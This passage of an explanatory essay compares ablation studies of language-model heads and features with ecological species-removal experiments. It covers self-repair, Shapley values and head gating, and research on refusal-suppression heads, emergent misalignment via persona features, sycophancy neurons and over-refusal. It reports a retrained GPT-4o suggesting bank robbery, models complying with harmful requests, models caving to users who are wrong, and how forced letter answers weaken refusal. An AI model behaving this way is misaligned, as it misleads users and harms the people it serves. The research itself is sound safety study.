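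Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output to test whether the next layer was responding to it. When they doubled the output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed it, the next layer's own output often pointed in the same direction as the missing one, especially in early layers, and so replaced part of it. The cancellation was selective, since the next layer reversed some parts of the earlier layer's output almost completely and strengthened others.

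These results suggest that some self-repair is a by-product of how a model normally works. They cannot explain all of it, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this cancellation between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a layer's whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. If one head doesn't correct an error, a later head still can. As evidence, they describe a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the error had already been corrected. But they have the impression that models don't repair the loss of some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token.

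### Missing species in bacterial communities

Ecologists have also found that many removals have little visible effect. In *Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms*, Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues (2025) grew 16 species of marine bacteria together on eight food sources, ranging from simple sugars to long polymers. For each food source, they also grew 16 communities that each lacked a different species, for a total of 128 removals. After seven two-day rounds of growth, they used DNA sequencing to identify which species had survived.

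In 115 of the 128 cases, the survivors were the same as in the full community, apart from the missing species. In 11 cases another species replaced the missing one, and in one case another species also disappeared. The largest effect occurred on acetate, where leaving out the dominant species allowed two others to survive.

The figure of 115 makes the communities look more robust than they were, because many of the species would have died out anyway. On the sugar raffinose, for example, only five of the 16 survived in the full community, so leaving out any of the other 11 made no difference. The figure also excludes changes in abundance, although these were statistically significant in only nine of the 128 cases.

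A species that replaces a removed one resembles a backup head, but Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues did not measure whether the species could perform each other's functions. They explain their results by the pattern of competition between species. In simulations with random interactions, the most disruptive removal in each community affected an average of 4.4 other species. The average fell to 1.9 when the simulated species also differed in how large a population each could reach alone. In the experiments, it was 1.0. In the second simulation, a species that can reach only a small population alone faces strong competition from nearly all the others, so losing one competitor makes little difference to it.

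If many heads in a language model each lowered a token's logit slightly, removing one would have little effect even if no other component compensated. Measuring the head's direct effect distinguishes this case from self-repair, because the direct effect would be small, whereas self-repair hides a large one.

The bacterial experiment left species out from the start instead of removing them from an established community, so in this respect it is more like training a model without a component than like an ablation. Other species also don't always compensate for a removal, even when they overlap with the species removed. McClure, Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Removal of primary nutrient degraders reduces growth of soil microbial communities*, found that removing the main degraders reduced growth even though the communities had redundant genes.

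### When even the sign is uncertain

Strong enough compensation reverses the effect of a removal. To predict a reversal, ecologists need to know how strong the direct effects are, but they can rarely measure them precisely. Peter Yodzis showed in 1988 that if ecologists know each direct effect only to within an order of magnitude, they often cannot tell whether a press will eventually raise or lower another species' numbers. Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, add that Yodzis found similar uncertainty about which species would change most. Yodzis warned ecologists not to assume even that adding predators reduces prey numbers.

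The earlier example with one predator and two prey shows how this happens. The predator's net effect on prey 2 was

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.52

If each of the three direct effects could be multiplied or divided by up to 3.16, a range of one order of magnitude, the net effect could be anywhere from −0.56 to +7.14. If each direct effect is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the net effect is negative about 14% of the time.

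Giordano and Altafini show that some signs can be predicted without any numbers if the species fall into two groups, with only positive links within each group and only negative links between them. If the community is also stable and each species limits its own growth, a lasting increase in one species cannot reduce any species in its own group or increase any in the other. Plants and their pollinators meet the grouping condition as a single group, and two competitors meet it as two groups of one. The predator and its two prey do not meet it, because the links between all three are negative and at least two of them have to share a group.

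The condition also fails for a copying head, a copy suppressor and the logit of the copied word. The copying head raises the logit and makes the suppressor more active, so all three would have to be in one group, but the suppressor lowers the logit. So a diagram of which head raises or lowers what isn't enough to predict whether removing the copying head will lower the logit.

For other networks, Giordano and Altafini offer a numerical test. If each direct effect lies between known limits, the largest and smallest net effects occur when every direct effect is at its upper or lower limit, so ecologists need to calculate the net effect only for these combinations. If all these combinations give the same sign, the sign of the net effect is certain. The predator example has eight combinations, and each additional uncertain effect doubles the number.

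Attayde and Hansson examined how predictable the signs of effects are in practice. They put three small perch in each of four plastic enclosures, kept four others without fish, and measured the growth of plankton after 14 and 28 days. They compared every enclosure with fish to every one without, which gave 16 estimates of each effect, and used these to simulate 10,000 outcomes. They counted a sign as predictable if at least 90% of the outcomes had the same sign.

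Most of the signs were uncertain. After 14 days, even the algae with the strongest positive and negative median responses did not reach 90%. Signs were clearer for broad groups of plankton than for single genera, and clearer after 28 days than after 14. But the 16 estimates came from only eight enclosures, and by Yodzis's rule of thumb the experiment would have had to run for some months to reveal long-term effects. The results therefore show how much replicates vary, a different source of uncertainty from the one Yodzis studied.

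Grouping components doesn't necessarily make ablations more predictable. Direct effects often had little relationship to the results of ablation, both for the whole layers in *The Hydra Effect* and for the single heads studied by Rushing and Nanda, who had expected heads to give clearer results than layers. Language model researchers can at least measure whether a removal improves or worsens a model's behaviour instead of predicting it, but the result may change when other components are missing.

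### Causal head gating

The method that Nam and colleagues used to identify interfering heads shows how often such labels change. They choose the gates, g, for all heads together to minimise

−log P(correct text) − λ × sum of σ⁻¹(g)

The function σ⁻¹ is negative for gates below one half and positive for gates above it. A positive λ therefore pushes gates open and a negative λ pushes them shut. Nam and colleagues limit this pressure so that predicting the text remains the main goal. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then start from that result to fit them once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ. If g₊ is a head's gate after the positive fit and g₋ is its gate after the negative fit, the scores are as follows.

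| Role | g₊ | g₋ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | g₋ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − g₊ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | g₊ × (1 − g₋) |

A head with g₊ = 0.95 and g₋ = 0.05 scores 0.05 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and about 0.90 for irrelevance, because its gate moved in whichever direction the pressure pushed it.

The next table gives their results by task. It shows the share of heads that scored at least 0.5 in the ten fits, which used different random seeds. Each range covers the four Llama 3 models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

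| Task | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0–0.2% | 51–59% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 0–0.6% | 22–56% | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

Nam and colleagues attribute the changing labels to dependence between heads, since a head that is useful alongside some heads may interfere with others. *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* (Han et al., 2025) similarly describes groups of interdependent heads and reports that suppressing heads outside a group can improve performance on that group's task.

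Noise in the fitting could produce a similar table. If every head had an independent 8% chance of being labelled interfering in each fit, about 57% of heads would receive the label at least once in ten fits and practically none would receive it every time, much as in the syntax results. Noise of this kind could not explain the 1.3% of heads (about nine) that interfered with mathematics in every fit of one 3-billion-parameter model, so those heads are the best candidates for removal.

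As a check, Nam and colleagues removed heads in order of their scores. The result is only weak evidence for dependence, because they left the other gates as the fit had set them. It confirms that the labels are meaningful within a single fit, but not that a head with different labels in two fits has opposite effects.

To test this directly, a researcher could take a head labelled interfering in one fit and facilitating in another. They would switch it on and off on fresh text, first with the other gates set as in the first fit and then as in the second. If removing the head helps under the first setting and hurts under the second, its role depends on the other heads. If removing it makes little difference under either setting, the labels were probably noise. Both explanations may be partly right, and Nam and colleagues recommend fitting the gates several times.

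They also used gates to separate two ways of presenting a task, such as asking for plurals with ten examples or with an instruction. They fitted the gates on five other word tasks to preserve performance with examples and destroy it with instructions, then tested them on plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. When they reversed the aims, it fell to 0% with examples and to 21% with an instruction. A set of removals that barely affects accuracy with one kind of prompt can therefore destroy it with another.

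### Removing components in combination

The earlier test removed two heads separately and then together. This is a factorial experiment, which shows whether one removal changes the effect of another. Suppose the scores for two other heads, A and B, are as follows.

| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 70 | 69 |
| **A removed** | 74 | 62 |

Removing head A raises the score by 4 points when head B is present but lowers it by 7 when B is absent. One possible explanation is that A interferes with B but can partly replace it when B is missing. Removing B alone lowers the score by only 1 point, so from separate tests we would expect a score of about 73 with both heads removed. The actual score is 62, and the difference of −11 is called the interaction.

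The average effect of removing A is (4 − 7) / 2 = −1.5 points, and for B it is (−1 − 12) / 2 = −6.5 points. These add up to −8, the total change when both heads are removed. If B will stay in place, the relevant figure for A is the gain of 4 points, so removing A can still be a good choice despite its negative average. The average is useful for dividing the total change between the heads, or when nobody knows which other components will be present.

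In Wang and colleagues' reduced model of GPT-2 Small, removing suppressor heads 10.7 and 11.10 together raises the logit difference by 0.97, but the gains from removing each alone add up to only 0.20. Averaging each head's gain with and without the other head present gives 0.555 for head 10.7 and 0.415 for head 11.10. A search that tested one head at a time would have greatly underestimated the effect of each.

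Gut bacteria can hide each other's effects even more completely. *Strain dropouts reveal interactions that govern the metabolic output of the gut* describes two species of *Clostridium* that carry out the same step in processing bile acids. When the researchers left out either species, the other did the job about equally well, so single removals would have suggested that neither mattered for bile acids. When they left out both, the community made no secondary bile acids, the products of that step, and the abundance of eight other strains changed more than a hundredfold.

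These averages are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. For more than two components, the researcher considers every order in which to remove them, records how much the score changes when each component goes, and averages over the orders. In symbols, the value for component i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i removed) − v(S removed)]

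Here n is the number of components, S is any set of components that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, and v is the model's score. The factor with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The values add up to the change in score from removing all n components.

GPT-2 Small has too many combinations of heads for researchers to calculate exact Shapley values. Its 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, which researchers can test, and 487,344 trios, which would take far longer. An exact calculation would need all 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of orders of removal. Each order requires 144 ablated versions of the model, so 400 orders require 57,600 runs through the test questions. If a head's effect varies between orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, its average over 400 orders has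 a standard error of 0.1 points.

Shapley values for all 144 heads would still be a poor guide to which head to delete. In a random order, a head is equally likely to be removed at any point, so half of its average comes from models that have already lost at least half of their heads. Such models probably fail at most tasks, and nobody intends to use them. It makes more sense to apply the method to a shortlist of, say, ten heads and keep the other 134 in place throughout. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all.

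## Components that hold back safe or unsafe behaviour

The earlier table of components that promote or suppress good and bad outputs also applies to safety. When a request is harmful, the safe output is usually a refusal.

| | The output is safe | The output is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The component promotes it** | Removal makes the model less safe. Example: a head that makes refusal more likely | Removal makes the model safer. Example: a feature for a malicious character |
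| **The component suppresses it** | Removal makes the model safer. Example: a head that lowers the refusal score | Removal makes the model less safe. Example: a feature for the helpful assistant's usual manner |

Refusing harmless requests, such as a request to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, makes a model less useful without making it safer. Any removal that increases refusals therefore also needs a test on harmless requests.

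### Heads that suppress refusal

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many of them comply with harmful requests. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, investigated whether these models fail to recognise harmful requests or recognise them and answer anyway. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from one of the model's internal vectors how likely the model is to refuse:

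refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the residual stream after the last layer, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and w and b are values fitted to 256 examples. Each example was taken from the last token before the model either refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one. The probe was right more than 95% of the time on new examples.

Yin and colleagues then calculated the score at every token of the reasoning. In models that do badly on safety tests, it rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. They call this fall the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short made the fall smaller and refusals more frequent.

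The team concludes that the unsafe models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but that something suppresses the refusal at the end. This conclusion depends on the probe detecting an intention to refuse. All the refused examples were harmful and all the answered ones were harmless, so a probe that detected only a harmful subject would have done just as well. The team also never trained the probe at the positions in the reasoning that gave the high scores. Training it on harmful requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered would separate recognising harm from intending to refuse.

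To find the cause of the cliff, Yin and colleagues scored each attention head by its direct contribution to the probe at that point:

s = w · c + b

where c is the vector the head adds to the residual stream. This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of a token's vector, and it likewise misses anything a head does through later components. Since b is the same for every head, only w · c shows which way a head pushes. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The team calls them refusal suppression heads.

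Yin and colleagues then set these heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the result to its usual size, which helps prevent incoherent text. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the refusal score. Removing 3% brought harmful responses below 10% on two tests, JailbreakBench, which contains openly harmful requests, and WildJailbreak, which contains disguised ones.

It is unclear what the 3% is a percentage of. The paper describes it in one place as a share of the suppression heads and in another as a threshold for counting as one. If a model had 1,000 heads and 100 of them suppressed refusal, 3% could mean three heads on the first reading or 30 on the second. Three heads would be much stronger evidence than 30 that a few components cause the problem.

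The experiment also doesn't show how much better the model became. Another model judged whether each response was harmful, and it would usually rate incoherent text as harmless. Yin and colleagues removed no more than 3% of heads in this test because removing many can make the text incoherent. They report no comparison with removing random heads, and they didn't measure needless refusals after removing heads. They tested general ability only on models they had retrained.

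*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) weakened attention heads that promote refusal but respond too strongly to harmless nouns. This reduced needless refusals while largely preserving safety. Choosing heads by their response to verbs or to the last token instead made the models much less safe.

Yin and colleagues list three drawbacks of ablation. Removing a head may damage other abilities, because its output mixes information for several tasks. Self-repair limits the benefit, and ablation requires changes to the software that runs the model.

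They therefore turned to training, using the 700 of 40,000 safety examples in which the final refusal score had fallen furthest from the level it reached during the reasoning. The table gives results for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first with 8 billion parameters and the second with 7 billion.

| | Before | Trained on the chosen 700 | Trained on all 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, JailbreakBench | 32.0%, 31.2% | 5.0%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 1.0% |
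| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 19.0%, 38.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | 42.7%, 45.4% | 41.7%, 44.7% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 40.7%, 41.8% | 41.4%, 41.2% | 41.3%, 39.9% |

Training on less than 2% of the examples brought most of the safety gain, with a slightly smaller loss on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Choosing examples by keywords or with a safety classifier gave broadly similar safety but used 21,566 and 5,616 examples respectively. The paper's table has no row for 700 random examples, so the benefit may come from the small number of examples rather than from using the cliff to choose them. Neither accuracy test measures needless refusals.

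### Heads that choose an answer letter

Some heads reduce refusals as a side effect of another task. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model refused many of the questions when it had to answer in its own words, but almost none when it had to choose a letter. When choosing a letter, it was about as accurate on the questions it usually refused as on the rest.

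The team ablated the ten heads that contributed most directly to the logits of the four letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically begins a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with averages gave similar results, and removing random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

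These heads interfere with refusal, but they may not be suppressors, because when the letters' probabilities fall, the probability of every other token rises, including the refusal word's. Comparing the refusal word's logit before and after the ablation would show whether the heads suppress it.

Another of the team's measurements suggests an earlier cause. When the question was multiple-choice, the model's internal state at layer 11 was already only about a third as similar to its usual refusal state. The letter choice formed only in layers 15 to 18, and heads there cannot affect layer 11 while the model reads the prompt. The instruction to answer with a letter probably matters more, since adding it alone made refusal less likely.

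### Safety features that other features hold down

A learned feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features counteract whatever does. Starfish held down the mussels at Mukkaw Bay in the second way. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for safety features in this position. They rank features by a number they call counterfactual activation potential:

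potential = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive measures how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates the feature. Suppression is the sum of the negative direct effects of other active features on the feature, and criticality measures how much refusals depend on it.

Swain and Dutta compared prompts that a model refused with reworded versions that it answered. They report results for ten features in each of three models. Suppression rose for 19 of the 20 features whose activation fell, but for only two of the ten whose activation rose. This fits the idea that some rewordings work by suppressing safety features.

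One weakness of the formula is that it multiplies drive and suppression after expressing each as standard deviations above or below the average feature, so two negative values give a positive product. A feature two standard deviations below average on both gets the same potential as an equally critical feature two standard deviations above. The ranking can therefore include features with little drive and little suppression.

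The measured drive also includes the suppression, because the residual stream contains what the suppressing features wrote. Suppose other components add 5 to a feature's input, suppressors subtract 4, and the feature needs an input of 2 to activate. Its measured drive is 1, which is too low to activate it, but without the suppressors it would be 5. Adding back the amount the suppressors subtract would give a better estimate of what the feature could do. It would also show whether a feature became less active because suppression rose, because its other inputs fell, or both.

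Restoring a single feature to its earlier activation rarely brought refusal back, and neither did weakening the features that suppressed it. Swain and Dutta conclude that refusal depends on several features together.

### Perturbation probing

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank neurons using two runs of a model on slightly different prompts. To study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, they compared prompts containing a true statement with prompts containing a false one. Each neuron's importance is

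I = c × Δa

where c is the amount that one unit of the neuron's activation adds directly to the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", and Δa is the change in its activation between the two prompts. If c is 0.3 and the activation rises by 2, the importance is 0.6. A neuron scores zero if it responds to the false statement but has no direct effect on the answer, or if it has such an effect but is equally active on both prompts.

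The score is only a way to choose neurons for further tests. Liu and colleagues applied it to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and ablated the 50 highest-ranked neurons for each. The ablation changed the relevant logits for refusal and sycophancy but had no effect for the other six behaviours, which included factual recall and arithmetic.

The refusal neurons mainly affect how the model words a refusal. Ablating them changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, most often from a stock refusal to a warning that the act was illegal or unethical. Only three responses contained harmful content, all with disclaimers. In a smaller test, however, the paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the researchers classified responses.

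For some requests, the same ablation made refusals firmer. Responses to seven of 17 prompts about suicide changed from unclear to a refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 neurons soften the model's wording, and that other neurons specific to suicide remained in place. They count the change as an improvement, but someone in distress may need sympathy and a helpline number more than a firm refusal. Only the full responses would show whether the refusals included these.

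The sycophancy neurons both help and harm. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-2B 30 factual questions, then challenged each correct answer by suggesting a wrong one. The model gave in on 36.7% of the questions. After they ablated 20 neurons, it never gave in, although the true rate could still be as high as 10% because they asked only 30 questions.

Ablation did harm when the question itself contained a false claim. On 200 such questions, the intact model corrected the claim about half the time, but it never did so with ten neurons ablated. Doubling the output of ten neurons instead raised the correction rate from 52% to 88%. In Qwen3-4B, doubling raised the rate from 49% to 63%, and multiplying the output by five made the text less coherent.

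Liu and colleagues explain both results by proposing that these neurons make the model reconsider a claim when someone contradicts it. Reconsidering leads to a correction when the user's question contains a mistake, but to an unnecessary apology when the model's own answer was right. By this account, doubling the neurons' output could also make the model give in to challenges more often, so both situations need testing, and the neurons belong in a different cell of the table for each.

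The result also depends on how sycophancy is measured. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the ablated model began by agreeing, then explained that the capital is Paris. A score based on the first word would count this answer as sycophantic, even though the next sentence corrects the error.

### Persona features that promote unsafe output

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model further on bad examples in one narrow field makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. For instance, after learning from incorrect advice on car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for features responsible for this change.

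They compared about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after such training and took the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on 44 test questions. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's residual stream to see which produced misaligned answers. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

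Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Making a malicious character more active helps the model reproduce bad car advice, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

The feature can also give an early warning. In mixtures of good and bad training examples, its activation rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers showed up in testing. Those answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the computer code examples were bad.

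Steering against a feature subtracts a fixed amount of its direction at every token, even where the feature is inactive, whereas ablation removes only as much of the feature as is present. Subtraction can therefore push the model in the opposite direction, so its success doesn't show that ablating the feature would work equally well.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. As a control, in each of three models they added 50 features chosen at random from those that training had changed most. At each feature's best setting, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06 to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for features chosen by their meaning.

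Subtracting one feature for megalomaniac statements reduced the share of misaligned answers from Gemma 2 9B to close to 1%, whether the bad training examples were about medicine, law or security. But in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the feature that produced the most misalignment when added did not reliably reduce it when subtracted, so a feature that can cause misalignment is not necessarily what causes it in a particular model.

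### Features that hold back unsafe behaviour

Bad training also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 features in GPT-4o whose activation had fallen most. Several of these features each made the misaligned models behave better when strengthened. The most effective was the one whose activation had fallen furthest, an "assistant persona" feature that is most active at the marker that begins each assistant reply. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

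Many of the features that best restored good behaviour produced only weak bad behaviour when reduced in the original model. But increasing the toxic persona feature produced bad behaviour, and reducing it restored good behaviour. OpenAI therefore describes persona features like the toxic one as drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protection against it.

We would expect this difference from a suppressor. A feature that holds back malicious answers may have little effect in a model that has no tendency to give them, just as a copy suppressor has little effect when no head is copying. Other protective features may also compensate if one is removed. A removal test on a well-behaved model could therefore miss the components that matter most when something goes wrong.

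Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results by strengthening features that bad training had weakened. The figures are for models trained on harmful medical advice.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The assistant's role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

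The evaluation used only eight questions, with 30 answers to each, so its results are less certain than those from 240 independent answers would be. Random features served as a control only in the test of which features produce misalignment. Such a control also matters when testing which features reduce it, because steering a model strongly in almost any direction might change the subject and so prevent a malicious answer. One of the features that restored good behaviour in OpenAI's study responds to sad news, and strengthening it made more answers incoherent.

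### Evidence that doesn't require removal

Removing components that hold back unsafe behaviour can weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers can learn much about these components without doing so.

Each component's direct contribution to a probe during a normal run is one source of evidence. Yin and colleagues looked for heads with large negative contributions. Components with large positive contributions push towards refusal, and finding them requires no change to the model.

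Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used a similar calculation. They wrote pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless, that differ in a single word. They took the average difference between the model's internal states while it answered the two as a direction for refusal. They then measured how far each head and neuron moved the internal state along that direction as the model answered the harmful prompts.

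Measuring only responses to harmful prompts can rank the wrong components highest. Suppose head A pushes towards refusal by 2.0 on both harmful and harmless prompts, while head B pushes by 1.0 on harmful prompts and not at all on harmless ones. A ranks higher, but only B's contribution differs between the two. Strengthening A would also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Subtracting each head's contribution on harmless prompts from its contribution on harmful ones would put B first.

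Chu and colleagues searched separately for heads that detect harm early and act through later components. They looked for heads that attend more to the differing word when it makes the request harmful.

Epifantsev and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B each open question ten times and grouped the questions by how often it refused. In the groups it refused more often, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt matched the refusal direction more closely. A researcher could use the same natural variation between prompts to check whether a particular head is more active on requests that the model refuses.

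Comparing different requests is difficult because they also vary in subject, length and wording. With a reasoning model, a researcher could avoid this by running one borderline request many times and comparing the runs that ended in refusal with those that did not. The comparison has to use the model's state after the reasoning, because its state at the end of the prompt is the same in every run. Even then, a sentence in the reasoning might both activate the head and cause the refusal, without the head contributing to it.

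A component that hardly varies will seem unimportant, just as birds would have seemed unimportant in Wootton's study without the cages. Large variation doesn't prove importance either, since Vetter and colleagues found that how much a feature's activation changed during bad training did not predict how strongly the feature affected behaviour.

Researchers can test a component's effect directly by strengthening it, which in a language model means multiplying its output by a number greater than 1. Ecologists can similarly add a species instead of removing one, as Attayde and Hansson did with perch.

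Chu and colleagues strengthened three groups of components: heads that detect harm, heads that push towards refusal, and neurons that strengthen the refusal signal. They tested six models on harmful requests with text added by an automated attack to prevent refusal. Strengthening all three groups raised the average share of safe responses from 43.2% to 69.7%, more than strengthening any one group did. Average accuracy on four general tests fell by 1.7%. A model that refused every request would score 100% for safety, so the evaluation also needs a test on harmless requests.

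Strengthening and removal need not give the same answer. The table shows invented refusal rates on harmful requests for three heads.

| | Output removed | Normal output | Output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a proportional effect | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Head with a backup | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Head already at its maximum effect | 60% | 80% | 80% |

Doubling the first head's output gives the same information as removing the head. Doubling the second head's output reveals an effect that removal would miss, but it shows only what the head can do at twice its usual strength, just as adding perch to a lake doesn't show what the existing perch were doing. Small increases, such as 10%, stay closer to normal operation and to Power and colleagues' definition of community importance, which concerns a small change in abundance.

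For the third head, even a small increase has no effect, although the model depends on the head. Natural variation can help reveal this dependence, because the head will be less active than usual on some prompts without any intervention. If refusals are also less common on those prompts, and the requests are otherwise similar, the model may need the head.

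## Deciding whether to delete a suppressor

A test can show that removing a component raises a score, but permanently deleting it affects everything the model does. The component may do useful work that the test didn't cover, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small does when it reduces overconfidence on ordinary text. Conservation managers take a similar risk when they eradicate an invasive species. Ecologists were still arguing about the removal of cats from Macquarie Island nearly a decade after it ended.

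### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies in the Southern Ocean, about 1,500 km south-east of Tasmania. Sealers brought cats there after 1810 and rabbits from the 1860s (Tasmanian Government, 2024). By one estimate from 1977, the cats were killing about 60,000 seabirds a year. In 1978 managers began to control the rabbits with myxoma virus, which causes a deadly rabbit disease, and by 2000 they had eradicated the cats.

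Seabirds benefited quickly. Grey petrels were breeding on the island in 2000 after an absence of more than 80 years, according to *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* (Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, 2009). But rabbit numbers then rose steeply, and the rabbits stripped much of the vegetation. *While the cat's away*, an Innovations Report press release about a 2009 study by Dana Bergstrom and colleagues, puts the changed area at nearly 40% of the island by 2007. Bergstrom and colleagues blamed the cat eradication, because the cats had suppressed unwanted rabbits as well as the seabirds that managers wanted.

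Dowding and colleagues objected that the virus programme had faltered at the same time. Managers could not get new virus from early 1999 to late 2000, and the last batch expired in April 2002. They used what remained over ever smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Rabbits also had more to eat, because the plants had recovered during two decades of low rabbit numbers.

Dowding and colleagues doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits, because the rabbits first established themselves when the island was full of cats and were abundant before 1978. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, most or all of those on the island. Dowding and colleagues replied that 2,000 surviving females could produce almost 40,000 young a year.

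The original study recorded the virus only as present or absent, so its statistical model could not reflect a dwindling supply. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* (2009), using instead the number of rabbits hit each year by virus-soaked air-gun pellets. For 2003 to 2006, they assumed that the expired virus had almost no effect. They estimated that removing the cats added about 20,000 rabbits by one set of population estimates and 40,000 by another. The virus's effect was statistically significant only with the first set, and they called it small.

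It looks small partly because it is the effect of a single hit. The model for the first set is

log₁₀(rabbits) = constant + 0.165 (if there are no cats) − 0.00034 × hits

Removing the cats multiplies the number of rabbits by 10^0.165, or about 1.46. About 485 hits in a year would cancel that increase, and the team's chart of yearly hits has a scale that goes up to 1,600. So although the reply is good evidence that the cats mattered, it is only weak evidence that the virus mattered less.

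The timing also made the two causes hard to separate. The original study had data from years with cats alone, with cats and the virus, and with the virus alone, but none from years with neither, so it could not estimate whether the virus changed the effect of the cats. Dowding and colleagues suggest that the virus did, because the disease blinds rabbits and probably makes them easier to catch. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017), an Australian research group, later attributed the rabbits' increase to a combination of the eradication, a less effective virus and the regrown vegetation.

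Language model researchers can avoid this dispute by running all four combinations on the same prompts. Developers would recreate it if they deleted a head in the same update that changed the model's training or instructions, then compared only the old and new versions.

The plan for removing the cats noted that rabbits might increase and included a budget for controlling them with the virus. The planner could not have known that production of the virus would stop. Deleting a component from a model carries a similar risk if another component compensates for the loss, because a later change to the model could remove the compensating component.

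A later programme eradicated the rabbits, rats and mice from all 12,865 hectares of the island. In 2009, Bergstrom's team put the programme's cost at more than AU$24 million, though Dowding and colleagues point out that managers had always planned to do this work. Ten years after the eradication, the island was still free of these pests, vegetation was returning and seabirds were nesting successfully, according to a news report summarised in Human Progress' *Macquarie Island remains pest free 10 years after eradication program*. Photographs in the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Book of Hope case study* show regrowth on one slope between 2005 and 2014.

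Photographs of a single slope are weak evidence by themselves, but fenced plots had already shown that native plants recover quickly once grazing stops. Managers therefore knew the main benefit from small trials before they treated the whole island. The cat eradication also achieved its original aim of protecting seabirds, and Bergstrom and colleagues themselves call it much needed. A removal can be justified despite a harmful side effect if the benefit outweighs the harm.

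### Models that improve after deletion

Pruning, the deletion of parts of a trained network, began as a way to make networks simpler. Nguyen and colleagues recount that two studies in 2019 removed many attention heads with little effect on performance. But in 2023, Held and Yang improved multilingual models' performance in a chosen language by removing heads that caused interference between languages. In 2024, Jin and colleagues improved question answering by removing heads involved in conflicts between what a model had learned and the information in its prompt.

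Other researchers simplified whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

W = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

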